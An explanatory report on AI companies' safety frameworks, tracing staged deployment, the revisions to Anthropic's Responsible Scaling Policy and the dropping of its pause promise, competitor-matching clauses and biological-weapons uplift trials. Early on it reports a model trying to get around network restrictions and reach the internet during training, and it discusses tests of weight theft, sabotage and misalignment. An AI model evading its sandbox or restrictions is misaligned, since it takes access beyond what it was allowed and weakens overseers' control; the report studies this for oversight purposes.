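# Governing the Pace of AI Capability Progress: Monitoring, Staged Deployment and the Limits of Capability-Tiered Release Rules

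## How companies tie the release of a model to its capabilities

Before releasing a new model, most of the largest AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could help cause a disaster, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or doing AI research without people. Many of these companies have also published a safety framework, a policy on how they will respond to the results. It describes capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger protections, and often sorts models into risk tiers, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 or OpenAI's High and Critical. The protections, or safeguards, include training a model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, monitoring users, and securing the model's weights (the numbers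 that make up a trained model) against theft.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed tying a model's release to its capabilities in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework for doing so in September of that year. At a summit on AI in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks.

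### One model from training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with a rare skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, gives enough dates and detail to follow a model from stage to stage. (A system card is the document in which a company reports a model's tests and safeguards.)

A model first learns from large amounts of data in pretraining, and further training then shapes it into an assistant. Anthropic's staff could see during Mythos Preview's training that it would probably be very capable. A company can stop at this stage, either by ending the run or by finishing it and shelving the model. Some of the risk already exists during training. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet in about 0.05 percent of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. In every case that Anthropic observed,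 it used the access only as a shortcut to complete its assigned task.

The next stage is internal deployment, the company's own use of the model. Previously, Anthropic's staff could use a new snapshot (a copy of the model saved during training) as soon as interim tests looked acceptable. This time the company kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leadership reviewed the findings and allowed wide internal use from 24 February 2026. A bad result could have kept the model out of the company's systems, but Anthropic later found that the checks had missed the most concerning behaviour, partly because a single day of testing drew attention to the most blatant failures. That behaviour emerged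 only in monitored internal use.

Anthropic then tested the model more fully, running evaluations on several snapshots, including one without safeguards, and giving the model to outside testers, some of them government bodies. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the results affect its risk assessment. At this stage, a company can hold the release, require stronger safeguards or limit who can use the model.

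On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave partner organisations that maintain important software access for cybersecurity work only. This is an example of staged deployment, in which a company releases a model to successively wider groups and can stop after any group.

The public got a successor instead, on 9 June. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 went to everyone with guardrails, and Mythos 5 went to vetted users without them. A model can still be stopped after general release. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended on national-security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an outside panel grades AI companies twice a year. A company can withdraw a model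 that runs only on servers it controls, but not one whose weights it has published.

### The if-then commitment

Companies usually connect test results to these stopping points through an if-then commitment. If a test shows ability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before it takes step Z. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

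In Karnofsky's example, ability X is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Safeguards Y require the company to offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and to keep the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't meet these conditions should not deploy or even store the model. Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, since a company that trains a model past the threshold is already storing its weights.

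Part of the appeal of tying release to capabilities is political. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who thinks they will never arrive can agree to the same policy, because the second person expects to pay for little beyond the tests.

Rules that tie a model's release to its capabilities depend on tests that detect a dangerous capability when the model has it. The most direct test would give novices a laboratory and a model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. That test is out of the question, so evaluators use stand-ins. The more realistic ones have people work with a harmless substitute in a laboratory. The cheaper and far more common ones ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these questions is easier than the real task, so a model that fails probably lacks the dangerous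 capability, but passing doesn't establish that a model has it.

These if-then rules worked well while models failed the evaluations. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was reaching the top of many objectively scored evaluations, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends across models and on reports from its own staff, which it describes as inherently subjective. Whether a model had crossed a threshold became a matter of judgement. Other companies had faced the same problem earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold and applied the stronger safeguards anyway, a step known as precautionary activation.

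### An invented example

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 September. The company's rule is that if a model can substantially raise a novice's chance of making a known pathogen, classifiers against misuse must withstand attacks by experts before the public gets access. The numbers that follow are made up.

The company starts with 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, on which working virologists average 60 percent. It sets an early-warning level at 45 percent, below the score that would seriously worry it, so that it has time to act. The model scores 38 percent with plain prompting. A second team then removes the refusal training, adds a search tool and gives the model longer to reason. This process of bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and it raises the score to 52 percent. If the company had stopped at 38 percent, it would have gone ahead without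 further checks.

A score of 52 requires further testing, so the company runs an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. Sixty novices attempt a harmless procedure with similar steps. Twelve of the 30 with the model succeed, compared with 6 of the 30 with only a search engine. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +43, so the model may not help at all or may help a great deal.

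Whether the company can release the model now depends more on the wording of the rule than on the data. It can release if the rule requires safeguards only once the company has shown that the model crosses the threshold, but not if the rule requires them unless the company can rule that out. Suppose it takes the cautious reading. After three days, its red team, the specialists who attack the safeguards, finds a phrasing that gets past the classifiers. It is now 25 August, and the repair will take five weeks.

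The company could wait until 29 September, or keep to 1 September but give access only to forty vetted laboratories. It could also release to everyone on 1 September with a filter that refuses nearly all biology questions. The red team can't get past this filter, but it also blocks students' homework questions. If the company had started on the classifiers in the spring, it would have released to everyone on 1 September with good safeguards, under the same rule and with the same test score.

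### The parts of a framework

METR finds nine common parts in the twelve frameworks and lists which company has which, as of December 2025.

| Part | What it covers | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model in service | 12 |
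| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will not release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the policy itself changes | 12 |

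All twelve companies have safeguards, but three lack thresholds, so it is unclear when their safeguards would apply. Only six companies have all nine parts: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon has eight, lacking only conditions for halting development.

Frameworks with the same components can set different requirements. Bengio and colleagues compare the risk tiers, and even the label "high" has different consequences across companies. Meta does not release a high-risk model, while Microsoft sends it for further review and requires mitigations. Unlike aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks also typically don't quantify acceptable risk. For reasons like these, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria.

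Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had still not published a frontier safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published no such document, including Mistral in France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents with a narrower purpose. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling four of the nine leading companies it grades to publish a full framework: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Since 1 January 2026, a California law that Anthropic endorsed has required the large developers it covers to publish a framework.

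The texts also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. Checking whether a company kept its word therefore means finding the version in force at the time. The two rows on halting are the most out of date. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

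### What a review can change

A review can change the date of a release, the people who get access, or the safeguards around the model. These changes have different effects, but news coverage tends to describe them all as "holding back" a model.

Delaying a release gives the developer time, for instance to repair a classifier, but withholds the benefits from everyone equally. Restricted access gives the model to some users first. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview because it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally strong tool, and a delay for everyone would not have given defenders that head start. Stronger safeguards can limit what the model will do without changing the release date or the audience, but they also cause it to refuse some harmless requests. The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 combined safeguards for the public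 with restricted access to the version without them.

A company may also make a release decision that its framework does not require. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after testing found a dangerous ability. This resembles an if-then commitment, but a footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A company with the same test results and the same policy could therefore have released the model.

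### Why delay is hard to measure

The delay a review causes is the time between the day the company would have released the model without the review and the day it actually released it. Only the release date is on record, because companies rarely publish planned dates and sometimes have none against which to measure a delay. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), an article on the June release, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said there was no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users.

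The published dates are of limited help. Mythos Preview went from internal use to limited release in 42 days, and the public got Fable 5 after another 63 days. But any launch needs some weeks of preparation, and the 63 days ended with the release of a different model.

Companies also run safety testing in parallel with other launch work, such as setting up servers. If testing takes five weeks and the servers take six, testing doesn't delay the release. If the servers take four weeks, the same testing delays it by one week. Outsiders can't tell from the release date alone whether testing caused a delay.

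The company's own account comes from Penn, who told Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the timing of Fable 5 had much to do with greater confidence in its guardrails. But a shortage of computing capacity would have produced a similar sequence of events, and *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that sceptics suspected such a shortage was behind the April restriction. Anthropic has said that its motive was purely safety. Both explanations could be true, since a company that lacks the servers for a wide release gives up little by promising a narrow one. The later public release doesn't settle the question, because either better guardrails or more servers could explain it. The suspension of Fable 5 has a clearer cause, a government order, so it isn't evidence of what internal reviews do.

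A more basic problem is that delay does not show whether a company follows its framework. Karnofsky hoped that companies would forecast when their models would reach a threshold and build the safeguards ahead of time. A company that does this can release its model on schedule, but so can one that ignores its framework. Changes in safeguards or access are better evidence, particularly when the company has published the finding that led to them and someone outside can check it. Such checks are still rare; Bengio and colleagues find few external assessments of compliance and no standard audits.

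### Release and pace

The rules described so far govern who may use a model that already exists. Pacing instead means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities rise, so that safety work can keep up. Release rules may do little to achieve this, because a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to help develop the next one.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this, which a model reaches when it helps to compress two years of progress into one. The arithmetic shows why release rules miss the point here. Keep a model of that strength from the public for nine weeks, let the company's researchers use it throughout, and they get eighteen weeks of progress at the old pace. (The company does lose sales in the meantime, and sales pay for computing, so there may be some drag in the other direction.)

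Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview falls short of the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The jump in capability was larger than the trend predicted, but the company attributed the excess to causes other than research done by AI. By then, staff had been using the model widely for weeks, while the public had no access to it.

To affect the pace of progress, rules have to apply earlier, during training or internal use. Some frameworks include such rules. OpenAI's requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical tier, whether or not the company plans to release it. Eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had some condition for halting development. Outside scrutiny of this stage has barely begun. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment, covering a single month, of the risks from AI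 agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute has asked OpenAI to evaluate such risks before broad internal use rather than after.

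## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the withdrawal of its promise to pause

In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. That promise could have limited the pace of progress as well as access to finished models. Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026. Its policy now requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing.

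### The 2023 design

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling dangerous microbes. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no serious risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, which might give dangerous information, but did so unreliably and added little to what a search engine would find. It required fairly ordinary precautions, including testing, refusal training, a usage policy and enough security to stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed some ability to act on their own. Anthropic had to secure the weights of these models against criminals and other non-state attackers, and could release a model only if expert red-teamers failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

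An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy gives the company's plans for ASL-3 in more detail. The company would use slower monitoring to look for what the classifiers missed, and a response team would patch newly found jailbreaks (phrasings that get past a model's safeguards). For security, several people would have to approve any access to the weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

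The levels above ASL-3 stayed largely undefined. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to define ASL-4 and beyond once it better understood what such models could do.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could not train a model without the right safeguards, just as a laboratory may not handle Ebola without the right containment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the last version with this promise. In it, the company commits "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels".

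The biosafety analogy is weak in one respect, because a laboratory knows which microbe it has ordered, while a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. Anthropic therefore had to repeat its tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods) and at least every three months. It also wanted a safety margin, with tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level.

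The promise to pause had an exception from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

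### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision since the first. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic retained the promise to pause but changed most of the policy around it. "ASL" now meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of models, and separate capability thresholds determined when each set applied.

Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold, rather than only run a list of tests fixed in advance. Other changes loosened the policy. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It dropped the sixfold margin, a rule about how much computing power to spend on elicitation, and a promise to protect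 ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on the original's answers. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now led only to further testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards.

Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had not fully followed the first version of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged the resulting risk to be minimal, which seems right for a three-day delay. But it resolved the problems with the testing interval and the margin by relaxing those rules.

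Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also split the threshold for AI research in two. AI R&D-4 meant fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and AI R&D-5 meant dramatically accelerating progress. But the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before training a model at the level below, so it could now train an ASL-3 model without having worked out how it would recognise the next level.

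Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, changed only a footnote on which attackers ASL-3 security must stop. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working under a state's control. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled ones. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. This is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use.

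### What version 3.0 put in place of the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite. Its central table lists, for each capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for the industry. It will keep its ASL-3 safeguards and expects to meet the industry standard. The plans and recommendations diverge at the highest threshold, for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model show that not even a leading state could steal or misuse it, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model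 itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This would mean roughly level 4 of the research institute RAND's five security levels, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states.

Anthropic's plan for such a model is more modest. The company will fund ambitious research on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for trouble, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at attacking its own safeguards. It also warns that it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced, and so may not meet the standard it has published for keeping the risk low.

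Anthropic withdrew a promise about future safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the safeguards already in place did not change. The company now uses "ASL" only as a name for its current protections, because it considers a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid.

Two new documents are meant to provide some of the pressure that the promise used to. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress. It says they are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to water a goal down just because it can't reach it. The early results are respectable. By 2 April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects it had planned. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a harder goal, which was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all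 the participants in its bug bounty combined (outsiders whom the company pays for each jailbreak they find). Anthropic completed this goal in October, almost three months early.

The other new document, the Risk Report, has more substance. A system card covers one model at its release, while a Risk Report comes out every three to six months and covers all of Anthropic's public models together. It also has to cover internal models that pose significant additional risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic describes how the catastrophe might happen, what its models can do, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and explains why the benefits justify that risk.

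If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the industry as a whole is high, but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose the risk anyway, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with those of competitors and report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

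Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned AI into eight claims that a reader can dispute one by one. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If they have it, the company thinks catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These claims give an outsider much more to dispute than a bare statement that a model has not reached ASL-4. Claude, whose own alignment is in question, also reviewed the assessment.

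External review is the weaker part. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to commission it only when a Risk Report covered a model past the AI-research threshold and was so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its officers and governing bodies judge the redactions. The terms of a review are good. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, they see a nearly unredacted report, and they can publish their criticisms. Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

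### When the policy still requires a delay

The remaining delay clauses are in an appendix on competitors. Two of them use the term "highly capable" for a model past the AI-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
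| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
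| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | Nothing under the appendix | No |

The fourth row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other three and describes the most likely situation. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies.

The clause on safe competitors can fail to apply even when every competitor deserves to be matched. If four companies are close behind Anthropic, all of them are safe, and Anthropic has an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all four only 24 percent of the time. The clause doesn't apply in the other 76 percent of cases.

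The delay clauses also don't cover biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic promises to keep ASL-3 safeguards on models that can help make such weapons, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't keep that promise.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Both delay clauses depend on the AI-research threshold, so the most important edits since February have been to its definition. Version 3.0 set the threshold at compressing two years of progress into one, with the pace from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Readers asked whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which differ because twice the input rarely gives twice the output.

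Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), of 2 April, settled that the threshold measures the rate of progress. Anthropic would compare the actual rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double the rate brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The policy also added a second way to cross the threshold: models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also states explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when no clause requires it to.

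Version 3.2, later in April, tightened the policy modestly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report and has to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, released in May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world without whom a well-funded team could not succeed, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The required ability seems higher and the required harm lower, so it is hard to say whether the threshold rose or fell overall.

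Version 3.4, of 8 July, raised the threshold for AI research. Progress must now be double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose that fastest rate is ninefold a year, but growth in computing power then slows, so that people alone would now achieve only fourfold. With AI doing much of the research, the company achieves sixteenfold. That is two years' progress at the fourfold rate in one year (4 × 4), so it passes the numerical test in version 3.1. It fails the test in version 3.4, which requires 81-fold (9 × 9).

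Anthropic says the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that in a case like this AI may only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That is a coherent thing to measure, but the policy would treat the model as below the threshold even though the company already depends on AI for half of its progress.

The other edits in version 3.4 tighten some disclosure rules and loosen others. Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted something, but it now only has to share the full text of a Risk Report with 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

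Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, but by then a model may already have crossed the company's threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a finding about Anthropic's stock-market filing by CASRAI, an organisation for research administration. Anthropic first wrote in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and by 10 November it had changed the wording to "has met". Techkoll also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. This evidence is thin, because Techkoll is a Swedish news site and its article is AI-written and secondhand. If the article is correct, the clauses for highly capable models are now in force.

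### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says the old policy had some successes. The company built better classifiers because it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic gives three main reasons for changing the policy anyway.

One is that the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell clearly when a model crossed one, and to use that to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which was not enough to either establish the danger or rule it out. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder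 to argue that others should do the same.

Another is that a single company may be unable to implement the safeguards for later levels. RAND's highest security level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

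Anthropic also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, and that US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.

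The case for dropping the promise depends almost entirely on this last argument, that pausing alone does more harm than good. Blurry thresholds explain why a pause would persuade few outsiders, but Anthropic had already shown with ASL-3 that a company can act without certainty. The 2023 promise was meant for cases where nobody can build the necessary safeguards, and it committed Anthropic to not training the model in those cases. The lack of safeguards is therefore a reason to drop the promise only if the argument about pausing alone is correct.

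Williams and Freund report one more consideration, that the old policy discouraged honesty about risk. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a strong incentive not to reach that finding. If the consequences are less drastic, Anthropic's staff can describe the risk more candidly.

### The critics' case

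A promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Critics argue that if the company can rewrite the promise as that moment approaches, it was never a commitment, and nobody should rely on the commitments that replaced it. Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic for this reason. The company had let them believe that the promise was binding.

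The dates support the critics. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's log, the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4, and with it an obligation that was close to taking effect. The new policy keeps only the higher threshold for AI research and has no equivalent commitment at the lower level.

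In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material. It also made the change openly and gave its reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic would probably never have paused under the old policy either, since from version 2.0 it could have invoked the exception that applied when competitors were careless. But it would have had to do so for a particular threshold, tell the US government, and argue for regulation, which would have been a public and perhaps alarming event. Now the equivalent admission goes into a periodic report. The loss is smaller than the loss of a pause, but it still matters, because a company thinks harder about whether it faces an emergency when it has to declare one.

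Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, since the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also value the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, which no other leading company did in a structured way.

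They still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. They are also concerned that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. They think it could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, they think Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

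### When matching rivals makes a tier meaningless

Google DeepMind made some of its safeguards depend on other developers before Anthropic did. Its framework of February 2025 describes some measures as recommendations for the industry collectively, on the grounds that they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has an exception closer to Anthropic's old one. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the competitor's.

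Whether such a clause makes sense depends on the kind of harm. For some kinds of misuse, a company's safeguards are less useful when its competitors have none. If five companies have models that can explain how to make a pathogen and four of them have no safeguards, an attacker will use one of those four, so the fifth company's classifiers achieve little.

With accidents, by contrast, one company's safeguards reduce the total risk even if the others have none. Suppose that each of the five models, without safeguards, has an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned behaviour. The combined risk is about 9.6 percent per year. If one company makes its model perfectly safe, the combined risk falls to about 7.8 percent, a drop of nearly the full 2 percentage points.

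Anthropic's delay clauses apply at the AI-research threshold, where much of the danger is of this second sort. If a model sabotages the training of its successors inside Anthropic, Anthropic has created that risk, and competitors' recklessness doesn't make it smaller. To justify going ahead, the company needs the other part of its argument, that falling behind would lose it more in safety research and influence than the pause would gain. A company may well lose its position if it stops for two years, but probably not if it stops for six weeks. The argument is therefore a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause, but a much weaker reason not to promise a short one.

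Williams and Freund also note a change in the default: Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two arrangements would often lead to the same result, but companies know little about each other's unreleased models and security. A company in doubt kept its safeguards high under the old default but doesn't have to raise them under the new one.

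If every leading company adopted the new default, none would have to accept strict safeguards, even if all were willing to, because none could see enough of the others' work to be sure what they were doing. A tier would then no longer stop anything, though it could still trigger reports and reviews, as Anthropic's does. These are worth having, but they leave the decision to the company.

Anthropic can slow down without being obliged to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks that same month. Amodei presents the company's steps as voluntary and wants legislation to cover everyone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports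 that Anthropic's October Roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of development, due in January 2027.

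## Biological-weapons thresholds: safeguards applied before the evidence was clear

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy reserved them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule it out. By early August, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made similar decisions about their own models, and all three companies called their decisions precautionary.

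### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4

Anthropic uses rule-out tests, which are easy enough that a model that fails is very unlikely to be dangerous, and rule-in tests, which are hard enough that a model that passes probably is. Rule-in tests usually require a trial with people. Most of the tests in the system card, which covers both Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, were rule-out tests, and they concentrated on biology. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own, and it relied on a US government agency that shares only high-level results to assess nuclear risks.

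The most direct evidence came from a small uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, so Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

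Under Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

That was a sensible way to treat a trial of this size. Anthropic reports the scores as 25 ± 13 and 63 ± 13 percent. If the margins are standard deviations across participants and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the uplift is roughly 1.7 to 3.6 times. If they are standard errors, the interval is wider.

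No model could have reached the upper bar of a 5-times uplift, because the control group scored 25 percent and even a perfect plan would have scored only 4 times that. Anthropic's alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means 80 percentage points more than the control group. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could hardly have shown that a model was dangerous. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error.

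The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
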